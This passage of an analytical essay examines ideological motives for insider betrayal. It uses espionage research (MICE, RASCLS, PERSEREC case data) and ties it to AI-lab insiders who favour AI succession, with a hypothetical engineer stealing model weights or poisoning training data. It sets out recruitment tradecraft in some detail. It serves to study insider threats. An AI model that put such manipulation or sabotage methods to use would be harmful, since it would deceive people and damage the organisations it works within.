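# Ideology as a motive for insider betrayal: the MICE framework, the case data and technologists who favour AI succession

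## Insiders, agents and the kinds of harm they do

Counterintelligence officers attribute betrayal of an employer or a country to four motives, which are money, ideology, coercion and ego. A person who acts from ideology puts a cause above their duty to the employer or country, and may serve that cause by spying, leaking secrets or wrecking equipment. Systematic research on such people is only about forty years old and rests mostly on American spy cases.

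The same worry now extends to companies that build artificial intelligence. Some people who work on AI hold the succession view, which is that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Does acting for a cause make an insider different from someone who sells secrets for cash, and would any difference hold for AI developers? People often claim that ideological insiders persist longer, are harder to detect and do more damage. Testing these claims requires some terms from the study of espionage.

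### Insiders, agents and handlers

An insider is a person whose job gives them trusted access to an organisation's secrets, systems or premises. Insider threat is the risk that an insider uses that access to harm the organisation or those it protects. Suppose Dana is an engineer at a company that trains AI models, and she can log in to the servers that hold the model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The company faces some insider threat from Dana and everyone else with the same permissions from the day it gives them access, whatever they think or want.

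Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses, treats any American citizen as an insider in the broad sense, not only people with a security clearance, the government's formal permission to see secrets. This definition fits her data, in which 44% of the 67 people who began after 1990 held no current clearance. Those without one relied on accomplices, memory, theft, lies or papers they had kept. If Dana resigns but remembers how the company trains its models, she keeps part of her access.

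Suppose a foreign intelligence service takes an interest in Dana's job. One of its officers gets to know her at a conference, and some months later she is copying files for him. She is now an agent, a person who secretly passes information to, or acts for, an outside intelligence service. He is her handler, the intelligence officer who directs an agent. (The word "agent" can be confusing because an "FBI agent" is a salaried employee, whereas in espionage the salaried employee is usually the handler.) *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the handler's aim as keeping the spy undetected and the information coming.

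Dana is a recruit, because someone else approached her. If she had written to the embassy unasked, she would be a volunteer. Volunteers outnumber recruits in all three periods that Herbig compares: 34 to 33 among people who began before 1980, 47 to 27 in the 1980s and 39 to 27 since 1990. Friends, rather than professional recruiters, brought in eight of the 27 recruits since 1990, and relatives brought in three. The distinction between volunteers and recruits bears on motive, because a recruiter can use money, flattery or threats on someone who had no thought of betrayal, whereas a volunteer must already have a reason of their own.

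### Four things an insider can do

Dana could harm her employer in four main ways, which differ in who gains and in how long she has to hide.

If Dana has a handler, she is committing espionage for a foreign state. In the classic form that Herbig sets out, one government uses an agent to secretly collect information that another government wants to control. The foreign state benefits, and it benefits more the longer the victim stays unaware, since a company that discovers the theft will change its security and its plans. So Dana has to keep the secret for as long as the arrangement lasts and, given the prison sentences, for long after, which is wearing. Christopher Boyce began spying for the Soviet Union in 1975, aged 22, by stealing documents from the secure vault where he worked for the defence contractor TRW. Ten years later, from prison, he told a Senate subcommittee that "there was no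 excitement; there was no thrill", and described the fear he woke up with before going back into the vault.

A leak is unauthorised disclosure to the press or the public, without a foreign handler. If Dana sends her company's internal test results to a newspaper and it publishes them, rival firms and intelligence services can read them too. Wilder notes that most leakers receive no payment. Dana may want to hide her name, but she cannot hide the leak, because its purpose is to make the results public. Some leakers do not hide their names either. Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, has talked openly about what he did.

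American law blurs this difference. Prosecutors have charged leakers under the same statutes as spies, and Herbig codes all seven leakers in her data as cases of classic espionage too. The leaker category is also loose, since one of the seven, the Pentagon official Lawrence Franklin, gave classified information to two lobbyists rather than to the press or the public. Leaking and spying are still worth separating when studying motive, because a spy may have to lead a double life for years, while a leaker may need to go unnoticed only until the story runs.

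Dana might instead copy the weights and take them to a rival company that has offered her a job. Theft by one company from another is usually called industrial or corporate espionage, while "economic espionage" most often means theft by or for a foreign government. The competitor gains, and Dana probably does too. The weights are a trade secret, which US law defines as information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because other people do not know it. If the rival published the files, it would destroy their value, and if it admitted where they came from, it would invite a lawsuit. Both sides therefore have reason to keep quiet for as long as the files are useful, even if Dana's part took only an afternoon. No federal statute dealt with this kind of theft until the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which may help to explain why Herbig codes only one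 of her 209 people under economic espionage.

The last possibility is sabotage, deliberate damage to an organisation's systems, products or premises. It doesn't require stealing anything. Dana could delete the weights, or she could tamper with the training data so that the model fails in some way that nobody notices for a year. Her colleagues would spot the deletion quickly, and after that she would only need to hide her identity, if she cared to. With tampering, she would also need to hide the act itself, because the harm continues only until somebody finds it. A competitor or a hostile state may profit from either, but a saboteur can also act purely out of a grudge or for a cause, with nobody else benefiting.

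Some causes have no intelligence service behind them, which affects which of these acts are open to a believer. Somebody who wanted to help Cuba in the Cold War could approach Cuban intelligence, but somebody who wants AI to succeed humanity has no equivalent service to approach. That person could still leak or sabotage, since neither requires an outside organisation, and theft for a competitor requires only a company that would build AI faster or with fewer scruples.

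### Why access matters more than skill

Intelligence services will pay people who do not yet have access to secrets. Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American who had studied in Shanghai, went back there to look for work. Chinese intelligence officers befriended him and encouraged him to apply for US government jobs. Herbig recounts that they paid him $10,000 when he took the State Department's entrance examination and $20,000 when he took it again. He failed both times. They gave him another $40,000 when he applied to the CIA. Shriver had no training as a spy and never saw a classified document. The officers paid him $70,000 in total for the chance that he would one day hold a job with access to classified information.

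John Walker's career supports the same conclusion. The FBI's *The Year of the Spy*, a short official history of five cases from 1985, describes him as a US Navy communications specialist who gave the Soviet Union cryptographic secrets for more than 17 years. After he retired from the Navy, he had more practice at espionage than almost anyone in the country, but he still wanted people with access to the papers, so he recruited his brother, his son and a close friend, all of whom held clearances.

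An outsider has to get past the guards and passwords, but an insider like Dana already has a badge and a login. She usually opens sensitive files as part of her job, so she looks like she is doing her job even when she isn't. If she lacks tradecraft, the techniques for communicating and delivering material without detection, a handler can teach her, but he can't give her a position at the company.

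Skill still matters, though, because access lets an insider obtain secrets but doesn't get them safely to a buyer. Of the 74 Americans who began spying in the 1980s, the authorities intercepted 39% before they had passed anything, against 9% of those who began earlier. Herbig attributes the difference to young enlisted servicemen who volunteered to spy for money and usually failed. Many volunteers still went to foreign embassies, even though newspapers had widely reported that the FBI watched the entrances of the likely ones. A leaker or a saboteur has no foreign buyer to reach, so clumsiness is presumably less of a problem for them.

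### How spy cases became a field of research

Most insider research descends from a run of American arrests in the mid-1980s. The press called 1985 the "year of the spy". Walker's arrest came in May, after a tip from his ex-wife. Sharon Scranage, a CIA clerk in Ghana, faced charges in July for giving her boyfriend, a cousin of Ghana's head of state, the identities of people working with the agency. In November, within five days, the FBI arrested three more:

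- Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who had sold documents to Israel;
- Larry Wu-tai Chin, a former CIA translator who had worked for China;
- Ronald Pelton, formerly of the NSA, who had money problems and had sold what he knew to the Soviet Union.

Sources disagree on whether espionage arrests peaked in 1985. Herbig's report counts eleven Americans arrested that year and calls it a record, while the FBI claims twelve arrests in 1984 alone and speaks instead of a "decade of the spy". The totals may cover different people. *Experts Begin Task of Assessing Damage* (1985), a press report, also put the number of arrests higher in 1984, but described 1985 as remarkable for how serious the cases were and how long the spying had gone on.

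In June 1985, after the arrests of Walker and three other current or former Navy men, the Secretary of Defense set up a commission under a retired general, Richard Stilwell. The commissioners signed off on their report on 19 November, two days before Pollard's arrest. The DoD Security Review Commission's *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985) put the number of people with clearances at 2.6 million in the Defense Department and 1.2 million in industry. The commissioners judged betrayal rare in a population of that size, but they warned that one person with enough access could do "incalculable harm". They added that a leaker with no foreign employer can do as much damage as a spy, because the material may still reach a hostile intelligence service.

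The commission called the state of security research "deplorable". The Department was spending billions of dollars a year on security and very little on finding out what worked. Officials could refuse a clearance for excessive drinking, for example, but nobody had done enough research to show that heavy drinkers were more likely to give secrets away. The commission asked for money to study background checks, psychological tests and the polygraph, and for standards that based refusals on conduct likely to compromise secrets.

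The Defense Department responded in 1986 by founding the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, known as PERSEREC, to do behavioural research on the people it trusted with secrets. PERSEREC's staff began a database of American spies, compiled largely from press accounts, biographies and other published material. Their first report, in 1992, covered 117 people. The next two covered 150 and 173, and Herbig's, the fourth, covers 209.

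In the 1990s, the phrase "insider threat" referred mainly to employees who misused computers. Its meaning widened after the attacks of September 2001, and again after 2009, amid shocks that included two mass shootings at US military sites, Chelsea Manning's release of classified files to WikiLeaks, and Snowden's disclosures. Herbig thinks a framework that covers both an armed attacker and a clerk who emails the wrong attachment is too abstract for anyone to learn much about espionage from it.

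That leaves the spy database as the main source on motive, but it contains only people whose cases became public, and Herbig accepts that others remain undiscovered. She also considers 209 cases too few for more than simple comparisons of frequency. Of those cases, 186 involve classic espionage, including the seven leakers. The entry criteria all concern collecting or passing information, so the database includes saboteurs only if they also spied.

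## The MICE framework: money, ideology, coercion and ego

The best-known list of motives for spying is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion and ego. CIA officers give it as their stock answer to why people spy, and security managers also use it in companies. *All About MICE*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, applies the four motives to employees who secretly work for a competitor.

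### Where the acronym came from

Accounts of who coined MICE conflict. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, credits the FBI and dates the invention only to "many years ago". ASIS International credits the CIA with the four categories. *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations* (Petkus, 2010) describes the origin as uncertain but quotes Leo Carl, another writer on intelligence, who called MICE a "former Soviet KGB acronym". *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) says the term appears to have been first published in *On the Wrong Side*, the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. It adds that the idea was probably popular before it was published.

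Levchenko described the acronym as an American mnemonic, according to The Conversation's *How ordinary people are convinced to become spies*, though his career might explain why Carl thought it was Soviet. The letters spell a word only in English (the Russian for "money" begins with a D), but this is weak evidence of an American origin because plenty of KGB officers spoke English. It seems safe to say that the acronym was in print by 1988 and is more likely American than Soviet. These accounts don't establish whether it came from the FBI or the CIA.

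Recruiters considered these motives long before they had the acronym. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, *Studies in Intelligence*, 2013) reprints the advice that the Office of Strategic Services, America's intelligence agency in the Second World War, gave its officers. They were to learn a candidate's interests, weaknesses, religion and politics before approaching him. The list ended with "DO NOT TRY TO BUY PEOPLE". By the Cold War that warning had lost most of its influence, and Burkett says money is now the first motive a CIA officer thinks of.

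### What the letters mean

Money as a motive covers need as well as greed. Charney and Irvin include both a craving for wealth and the need to pay for a relative's medical care or a child's education. One of Petkus's cases is Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Ankara during the Second World War, who spied for Germany under the code name Cicero. His handler, L. C. Moyzisch, deliberately counted the banknotes slowly in front of him and later wrote that "through the money I had a certain power over him". The notes turned out to be counterfeit, and the post-war German government refused to compensate him. Bazna also disliked the British, but Petkus judges that money mattered more.

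Charney and Irvin define ideology as a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. The standard examples are Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union; Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, Americans who did the same; and Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who worked for Cuba. Charney and Irvin add that a cause can serve as an excuse for someone who wanted to spy anyway.

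The C stands for coercion in some versions of MICE and for the slightly different idea of compromise in others. Coercion requires someone to make a threat. Compromise, as Burkett describes it, usually begins when a person makes a mistake and believes that only a foreign intelligence service can save them from punishment. Such a person might approach the service unasked. Petkus cites Alfred Redl, an Austrian counterintelligence officer whose sexual conduct left him open to pressure and who spied for Russia before the First World War.

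Coercion is rare in real espionage cases, though common in spy films. Herbig counted every motive for each of the 209 Americans in her study, and only 11 of the 363 motives were coercion. This may be partly because coercion works badly. Burkett says that CIA training discourages it, because people who spy under threat are resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. They may also turn on the officer, who has to meet them in a country where both are breaking the law.

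The E usually stands for ego, but Burkett also gives excitement, and some versions give extortion, which largely overlaps with coercion. Charney and Irvin say that Levchenko used "ego" to mean a desire for challenge and adventure. Later users extended it to vanity, wounded pride and revenge, so it now covers an army officer passed over for promotion as well as a thrill-seeker. Petkus's main example is Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow over more than twenty years. Petkus thinks Hanssen may have wanted to outsmart his colleagues because his father never showed him approval.

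Hanssen, however, told interviewers that he had needed money for his family, including a $50,000 mortgage payment and his children's education, according to Wilson's *Reversal Theory* (2012), a study of the psychology of several American spies. So even a textbook case of ego could be classified under money. Charney and Irvin suggest that every category except coercion may be ego, since people use both money and causes to express what they think of themselves. That may well be right as psychology, but an ego category that covers nearly every spy would not help to sort cases.

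### A recruiter's list and an investigator's list

People use MICE both to recruit informers and to explain, after the fact, why somebody betrayed their employer or country. Jonna Mendez, a retired CIA officer interviewed in The World's *At the center of most spy scandals, you can usually find one* (2016), presents the four factors as leverage for turning a citizen into an informer. Petkus mentions both uses, saying that officers use the list to recruit agents and to judge volunteers and defectors who come forward on their own.

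Recruiting an insider and explaining a betrayal call for different evidence. An intelligence officer might learn that Dana, the engineer with access to her company's model weights, cannot pay for her father's operation, and offer her the money. If she accepts, he doesn't need to know whether flattery would also have worked. An investigator who later asks why she did it has a harder task. He knows that she took the money, but she may also have resented her manager or admired the officer's country, and he has only her word for much of this.

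Burkett and Petkus differ on the motives of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for Britain and the United States in the early 1960s. Burkett lists him under ideology. Petkus suspects that the ideology was partly cover for resentment, because Penkovsky's career had stalled over his father's service in the anti-Bolshevik White army. Penkovsky also asked his handlers for a general's commission in the US Army and wanted a photograph of himself in American uniform, which to Petkus looks more like ego than belief. His handlers could use both motives, but a researcher counting ideological spies has to decide whether to include him.

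Employers would like to use MICE for a third purpose, identifying future spies. Wilson thinks it gives security staff little guidance on what turns a conforming employee into a spy, and Charney and Irvin also doubt its predictive power. Debts, strong opinions and bruised pride are common among people who never betray anyone.

### One act, several letters

Herbig uses the case of Tai Shen Kuo to show how motives mix. Kuo, a naturalised American from Taiwan, ran an imported-furniture shop in New Orleans and did business in China. A contact there, whom the press later identified as a Chinese intelligence officer, encouraged him to find out what his friends in government knew about American policy towards China and Taiwan, and Kuo found two sources.

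The first was his neighbour James Fondren, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who was trying to start a consulting business. Kuo suggested that he write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong, at $800 to $1,500 each. The business never found another client. In 2001 Fondren returned to government work and regained his Top Secret clearance, and some of his later papers contained classified information.

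Kuo met Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, in 2006. Bergersen was thinking about retirement and wanted a well-paid consulting job, so Kuo offered him a partnership in a defence firm he claimed to be setting up in Taiwan. Kuo also paid for trips to Las Vegas and for Bergersen's gambling there. Bergersen believed his information was going to Taiwan, not China, a deception that intelligence officers call a false flag. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo putting a bundle of folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket while Bergersen said he would go to jail if anybody found out.

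Herbig puts money first for all three men, but she doesn't stop there:

- Kuo also had divided loyalties, towards China, and enjoyed the thrill of his double life.
- Bergersen also wanted to please his generous friend, and he wanted the recognition and the career that the partnership promised. He denied at trial that money had been his motive and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling.
- Fondren may also have wanted recognition.

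"Money" covers three different situations here. Fondren wanted income for a business with one client, Bergersen wanted money to gamble with and, later, a second career, and Kuo ran a business on both sides of the Pacific. Herbig concedes that ranking a person's motives from published sources is "subjective and inexact", even when done carefully.

MICE has no category for Bergersen's wish to please Kuo. PERSEREC's researchers had met this problem in their first report and, as Charney and Irvin explain, kept money, ideology and coercion but replaced ego with three narrower motives: disgruntlement or revenge, ingratiation (spying to please somebody), and thrills or self-importance. John Walker's son Michael testified that he had joined the family spy ring "for the money and to please my father". East German intelligence relied on a similar motive when it sent men to court lonely secretaries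 in West Germany. Many of the women acted out of real affection, so coercion would be the wrong label even though the relationship was a trap.

Herbig's later version has seven motives because it separates recognition from thrills, and it replaces ideology with the wider category of divided loyalties. Taylor and Snow, in *Cold War Spies*, use four motives, as MICE does, but with ingratiation and disgruntlement in place of coercion and ego. One team might therefore count a spy under ego whom another would count under disgruntlement, so comparisons between studies need care.

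### What money meant to Aldrich Ames

Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and sold information for $50,000. He kept selling secrets until his arrest in 1994, for an estimated $2.7 million in all. On the face of it, his motive was money, the M in MICE. "I did it for the money. Period," he said, in an account that Wilson quotes.

In 1985 Ames was going through an expensive divorce and wanted to marry his girlfriend, Rosario. He said he had wanted the cash to guarantee that the couple would survive, not to buy a car or a house. In another interview, which Herbig cites, he said the money had mattered for "what it said about me", namely that he was not a failure. He also admitted that a financial counsellor could probably have solved his debts legally. On this evidence, his debts were ordinary, but he connected them with his fears of losing Rosario and of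 being a failure. MICE covers the fear of failure under ego but has no category for the fear of losing Rosario.

Ames may have given a more flattering account of himself than the facts support. He said that he did not want a car or a house, but Burkett records that, on a salary of less than $70,000, he bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash and drove to work in a $40,000 Jaguar. Wilson warns readers to expect rationalisation, exaggeration and outright lies from convicted spies. Still, Ames objected to ranking motives at all. He said that to "declare that one factor provides the explanation" was to deny how a person feels, thinks and acts.

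### Burkett's alternative

Burkett thinks MICE has "outlived its usefulness", mainly for practical reasons. Officers who learn to ask which weakness will move a person keep looking for weaknesses after they have recruited him. If they decide that an agent spies for money, they try to control him by withholding it, and an agent who believed in the work starts to feel like hired help. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a post-war American intelligence officer, who had often seen colleagues cut off funds to enforce discipline and thought this frequently produced unreliable information. Burkett also doubts that resentment or a need for cash can keep somebody spying for decades.

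Burkett's replacement for MICE comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* (1984) describes six ways people get others to comply with requests. Burkett's colleague Steve Kleinman arranged them into the mnemonic RASCLS: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. Suppose the officer who met Dana at a conference has read Burkett's article.

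The officer starts with reciprocation, the obligation people feel to return a favour. He answers a question about visas for Dana's cousin and always brings something to eat and drink. These small favours give him a reason to see her again, and later to ask for something back. He can also create an obligation without giving her anything. Cialdini tells of a Boy Scout who tried to sell him a $5 circus ticket and then, before he had answered, offered him a $1 chocolate bar instead. Cialdini doesn't like chocolate, but he bought two. The boy seemed to have made a concession, so Cialdini felt he owed one in return. Dana may feel the same if the officer asks her for a design document and then settles for a staff telephone list.

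The officer's authority comes partly from appearances. He dresses well, hints that he can hire consultants on generous terms and lets Dana see that a powerful organisation backs him. Once she is an agent, his authority depends more on knowing things she doesn't, such as how to travel to a meeting safely. Burkett wants this authority to stay in the background. He thinks an officer who has to threaten to stop the payments has not built enough influence.

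The officer also uses scarcity. People value an opportunity more when they might lose it, so he tells Dana that his superiors will end the relationship unless she proves useful soon. If she has told him that her company should share its research with the world, he presents his offer as a brief chance to act on what she said. The deadline helps with what Burkett calls the free-rider dilemma. Someone who shares a cause can leave the risks to others and still benefit if it succeeds, but a deadline makes it harder to wait for others to act.

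Commitment and consistency work by small steps. Dana agrees over coffee that scientists in rival countries need informal ways to talk. A month later she hands over the telephone list, which is internal but hardly secret. When the officer asks for something more sensitive, he reminds her that she has already shared information for the good of both countries. Burkett stresses that this need not be blackmail, because the officer is relying on her wish to be consistent. As evidence, Burkett cites the Korean War, when Chinese and North Korean interrogators got captured American airmen to confess on film to dropping "germ bombs". They began by having a prisoner admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then had him write the admission down, expand it and defend it. The method failed with some prisoners but produced enough confessions to be useful as propaganda.

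To build liking, the officer looks for things he and Dana have in common, praises her work and becomes first her friend and then her confidant. He wants her to believe that he is one of the few people who understand her, perhaps the only one. The friendship also lets him find out where she feels undervalued, the sort of weakness an officer trained on MICE would have looked for from the start.

Social proof is the tendency to judge what is correct by watching what other people do. Spies can't watch other spies, so the officer supplies examples. He mentions earlier partners who brought out documents in a certain way, or famous agents whose spying, as he tells it, helped free their countries. His presence also reassures the agent by reminding her that an organisation thinks she is doing the right thing.

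Burkett then returns to cases that people usually attribute to money. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the CIA in Vienna from 1953 to support a wife and a mistress. But his handler, George Kisevalter, also helped him look competent at his official job, encouraged his feeling that the Soviet state had betrayed the peasants, and reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the regime.

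Ames had meant to make a single sale. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, paid him, then told him that the KGB's only concern was his safety and that it could not protect him unless it knew which Soviet officers could tell the CIA about him. Ames took out a notepad and wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. This account comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and he had good reason to make himself look skilful.

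### What each framework can explain

RASCLS explains better than MICE how an agent gets from one act to the next. Ames's debts can explain why he sold secrets for $50,000, but not why he kept spying for the next nine years. Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for his holidays and asked him for publicly available reports before asking for restricted and classified ones. A list of motives leaves out that sequence, and Bergersen's behaviour is hard to understand without it.

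Much of the criticism of MICE is aimed at a version that its defenders don't hold. *The art of agent-running*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay that defends the acronym, says that several of the four letters usually applied to the same agent. ASIS International likewise says that most recruits have more than one motive. So Kuo and Ames are not counterexamples just because each fits two or three letters. But if any combination of four broad motives counts as a fit, and ego can be read broadly enough to cover most other motives, then almost no case could count against the framework.

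Defenders can also point out that recruiters knew about the gradual approach decades before Burkett wrote. *In FBI-KGB spy war, prevention is the key*, a 1985 report in the Christian Science Monitor, describes a growing friendship, a harmless document handed over as a favour, some money, and then requests for increasingly sensitive documents. Burkett himself says that the CIA's best recruiters already use many of his principles without knowing the psychology behind them. His claim to firmer evidence is also open to doubt. Cialdini's principles rest on experiments, but the experiments Burkett describes involve modest requests, not treason. For espionage, he reinterprets famous cases and does not compare recruitments that followed the method with recruitments that didn't. A clever reader could find liking or authority in almost any relationship, which is the same problem MICE has with finding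 ego in almost any spy.

The most serious limit of RASCLS is that it applies only where there is a recruiter. Most of the spies in Herbig's data volunteered, as Ames did, and leakers and saboteurs may have no handler at all. Their first step still needs explaining, and a list of motives such as MICE, though crude, at least addresses that question.

Some of the six principles might operate without a handler, since friends and colleagues also supply social proof, and people can feel bound by what they have said in public. Burkett applies two of the principles to Penkovsky, who kept spying after it became clear that the Soviet authorities were closing in. Burkett suggests that people who have sacrificed a great deal for a belief will go to great lengths to keep it.

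## What makes a motive ideological

An ideological motive here means a commitment to a cause or doctrine that an insider puts above their duty to their employer or country, and that leads them to act. Burkett counted Oleg Penkovsky as an ideological spy, while Petkus suspected that he acted out of resentment. To settle that disagreement, they would have to agree on what counts as an ideological motive.

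For an insider's motive to be ideological, three things must be true. The insider holds a general belief about how people ought to live or be governed, or about what the future ought to hold. They rank that belief above their duty when the two conflict. And without the belief, they would have done nothing, taken different material, or given it to someone else.

Charney and Irvin's definition of ideology covers only the belief. A belief becomes a motive only when someone ranks it above their job and acts on it. Many people with strong beliefs keep their employer's secrets, so they have an ideology but no ideological motive. The belief doesn't have to be the person's only motive, and it can be homegrown, half thought out or false. The succession view is general enough to count as an ideology, since it concerns which kind of intelligence ought to lead, but it must meet the same condition to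 be a motive.

### Four motives that resemble ideology

Suppose Dana copies her company's model weights and sends them to a laboratory in the country her parents came from, because she wants that country to prosper. Her motive is attachment to a country or people. Stout (2016), in *The Big Breach*, an essay on American espionage, separates spies with ethnic or cultural ties to a foreign country from spies who thought another political system was better than the American one. Dana's attachment could easily survive a change of government in her parents' country, whereas an American who spied for the Soviet Union in the 1930s out of belief in Communism would have lost that reason to help if Russia had become capitalist.

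Dana might instead be angry that her manager gave her project to someone else. Herbig defines disgruntlement as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment at one's treatment, usually at work. This complaint is about Dana herself, and an apology or a promotion might end it. But people generalise from their own treatment. Dana may come to believe sincerely that no private company should control such a technology, even though that belief began with losing her project.

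Conscience about a specific wrong is harder to separate from ideology. Suppose Dana finds out that her company hid a dangerous test result. She accepts the company's stated principles but thinks it broke them, and she would have no reason to act if it published the result. Stout describes leakers in roughly this way, as people who want to stop a particular policy. His examples include Snowden, Manning and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked documents on the Vietnam War. But someone may object to one war because they are a pacifist, so the boundary is a matter of degree.

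Ana Montes, a standard example of an ideological spy, shows how hard it can be to distinguish an objection to one policy from a wider commitment. At her sentencing in 2002 she called American policy towards Cuba "cruel and unfair" and said she had felt morally obliged to help the island defend itself. Read literally, this is an objection to one policy. But she secretly helped Cuban intelligence, which does little to expose or change a policy, and this makes a wider commitment more likely.

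Lastly, the laboratory's director may have appealed to Dana's desire for recognition by telling her that nobody else understands the model as she does. Herbig defines recognition as the desire for reward and acknowledgement of one's talents, including the private satisfaction of advising someone powerful or admired. If Dana wants recognition, any prestigious laboratory could provide it, whatever its politics.

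### PERSEREC's wider category

PERSEREC's database counts ideology only as part of divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as "a commitment by American citizens to another country or cause" when they rank it above their own country. She includes belief in Communism, support for terrorist groups and help to other countries. An engineer who helps the country of his birth therefore goes into the same category as a convert to revolutionary socialism with no foreign relatives.

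The wording has also changed. PERSEREC's 2008 report, as Stout quotes it, counted people as having divided loyalties if their loyalty to another state or cause came "in addition to or in preference to" their loyalty to America. That included someone who felt equally loyal to two countries. The 2017 version, taken strictly, requires the person to rank the other country or cause higher.

A broad category is reasonable for a security officer, who has to protect the same documents from another country's patriot and from a revolutionary, but it works less well for studying belief. Herbig sets four background factors beside divided loyalties: citizenship by birth or naturalisation, foreign relatives, foreign business or professional contacts, and foreign cultural ties such as speaking the language of origin at home. These could help to find someone attached to another country, but they would probably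 miss an American-born convert to a doctrine and would certainly miss a doctrine that belongs to no country.

### Kadish, Abujihaad and Laatsch

Ben-Ami Kadish came from Connecticut but grew up in British Palestine from the age of four. He fought for Israeli independence, served in both the British and American militaries in the Second World War, and then worked as a mechanical engineer at a US Army arsenal in New Jersey. From 1979 to 1985, Yosef Yagur, an Israeli consular official in New York, telephoned him with the titles of classified documents. Kadish took roughly 150 documents home from the arsenal's library, and Yagur photographed them in Kadish's basement. They included material on nuclear weapons, a modified F-15 fighter and the Patriot missile system.

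The FBI did not arrest Kadish until 2008, when he was in his eighties. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an unregistered agent of Israel. Under the plea deal, prosecutors dropped a spying charge that could have brought the death penalty, according to Ynet's *US man who gave secrets to Israel spared prison*. The judge fined him $50,000 but, citing his age and infirmity, did not send him to prison. Kadish told the court, "I thought I was helping the state of Israel without harming the United States."

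Herbig classes this as divided loyalties and describes Kadish as holding his two allegiances effortlessly. That fits the 2008 wording better than the 2017 one. The case is weak evidence of ideology because Kadish let Yagur choose the documents, and his only explanation on record is that he wanted to help a particular state. Friendship may also have played a part, since he stayed in touch with Yagur for decades and visited him in Israel in 2004. On the public evidence, attachment to a country and its people is the better label. Support for a Jewish state is arguably a doctrine too, and Kadish had fought for it. If a letter from 1979 turned up in which he gave that doctrine as his reason, a researcher should recode him.

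Hassan Abujihaad is a much clearer case. He joined the US Navy in 1995 as Paul Hall, converted to Islam and took the surname Abujihaad, which means "father of holy war". While serving as a signalman on a destroyer, he ordered videos promoting violent jihad from Azzam Publications, an Islamist website based in London. In emails to the publishers, he praised fighters whose "only mission in life" was to make God's name supreme. He also described, with evident pleasure, how frightened his officers had been after al-Qaeda bombed another American destroyer, the USS Cole, in October 2000.

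British police later searched the home of the website's founder, Babar Ahmad, and found a disk with a classified plan for a Navy battle group's voyage from California to the Persian Gulf. The group included Abujihaad's ship, and the file described weaknesses in the ships' defences. The FBI arrested Abujihaad in 2007, and a jury convicted him in 2008 of disclosing classified information and giving material support to terrorists. The judge overturned the material-support conviction because of how he interpreted the statute and sentenced Abujihaad to ten years for the disclosure.

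Abujihaad had a general doctrine, chose recipients who shared it, and put it above the lives of his shipmates. He may well have wanted the website publishers' approval too. Herbig mentions him in a passage about people who betray secrets to help others, and notes that he sought personal contact with the publishers. But a sailor could have found many people who were easier to impress, and his beliefs explain why he wanted the approval of these men in particular.

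Nathan Laatsch worked in information technology for the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, identified in news reports as Germany. As quoted in ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, he called the administration's recent actions "extremely disturbing". He offered secrets to "support the values that the United States at one time stood for". An undercover FBI agent took over the correspondence. Laatsch copied documents by hand at his desk, carried the notes out in his socks and lunchbox, and on 1 May left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park in Virginia.

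A week later he asked for citizenship in return, because he did not expect things in America to improve in the long term, according to the Department of Justice's press release *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*. He said he was "not opposed to other compensation" but did not need it. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, after he had sent a second batch, and prosecutors charged him with attempting to transmit national defence information to a foreign government. On 26 August 2026 he pleaded guilty to transmitting such information, which carries a maximum sentence of life. Under the plea deal, reported in JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*, Laatsch will recommend at least 11 years and prosecutors no more than 18. The judge will sentence him on 27 January 2027.

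Laatsch objected to an administration's values as a whole, which is broader than conscience about a specific wrong. His choice of documents supports this reading. He wrote in a note on the drive that he had chosen them partly by guessing what the recipient would like, whereas someone trying to expose one abuse would have copied the papers about it. Stout describes an ideological spy as someone who prefers another country's political system. Laatsch did not fit that description, because he appealed to America's own earlier values, though he did not name them in the passages that have become public. Stout had also predicted in 2016 that a Trump presidency might lead some officials to spy for friendly democracies.

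The order of events suggests that political belief prompted the offer, since he asked for citizenship only after the first delivery. But he may have wanted a way out of the country from the start and waited to mention it. He also seems to have enjoyed his own cleverness. ClearanceJobs, a website for people with security clearances, quotes him explaining that other people under investigation made "stupid mistakes" that he could avoid. Ideology looks like the best label for the initial offer, but that label is much less certain than it is for Abujihaad.

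### The argument that ideology is only a vehicle for ego

Some psychologists of espionage would reject the label even for Abujihaad. Irvin, in an essay building on the work of his co-author, the psychiatrist David Charney, argues that no spy is really motivated by ideology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People adopt an ideology that suits a worldview they already have, so the ideology organises their beliefs and does not create them.
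2. Acting for the ideology makes the spy feel righteous or superior.
3. Those feelings relieve what Charney considers the core of every insider spy's psychology, an intolerable sense of personal failure "as privately defined by that person".
4. If an outside factor such as ideology or money were enough to motivate espionage, everyone with access to secrets would be open to it, and espionage is in fact very rare.
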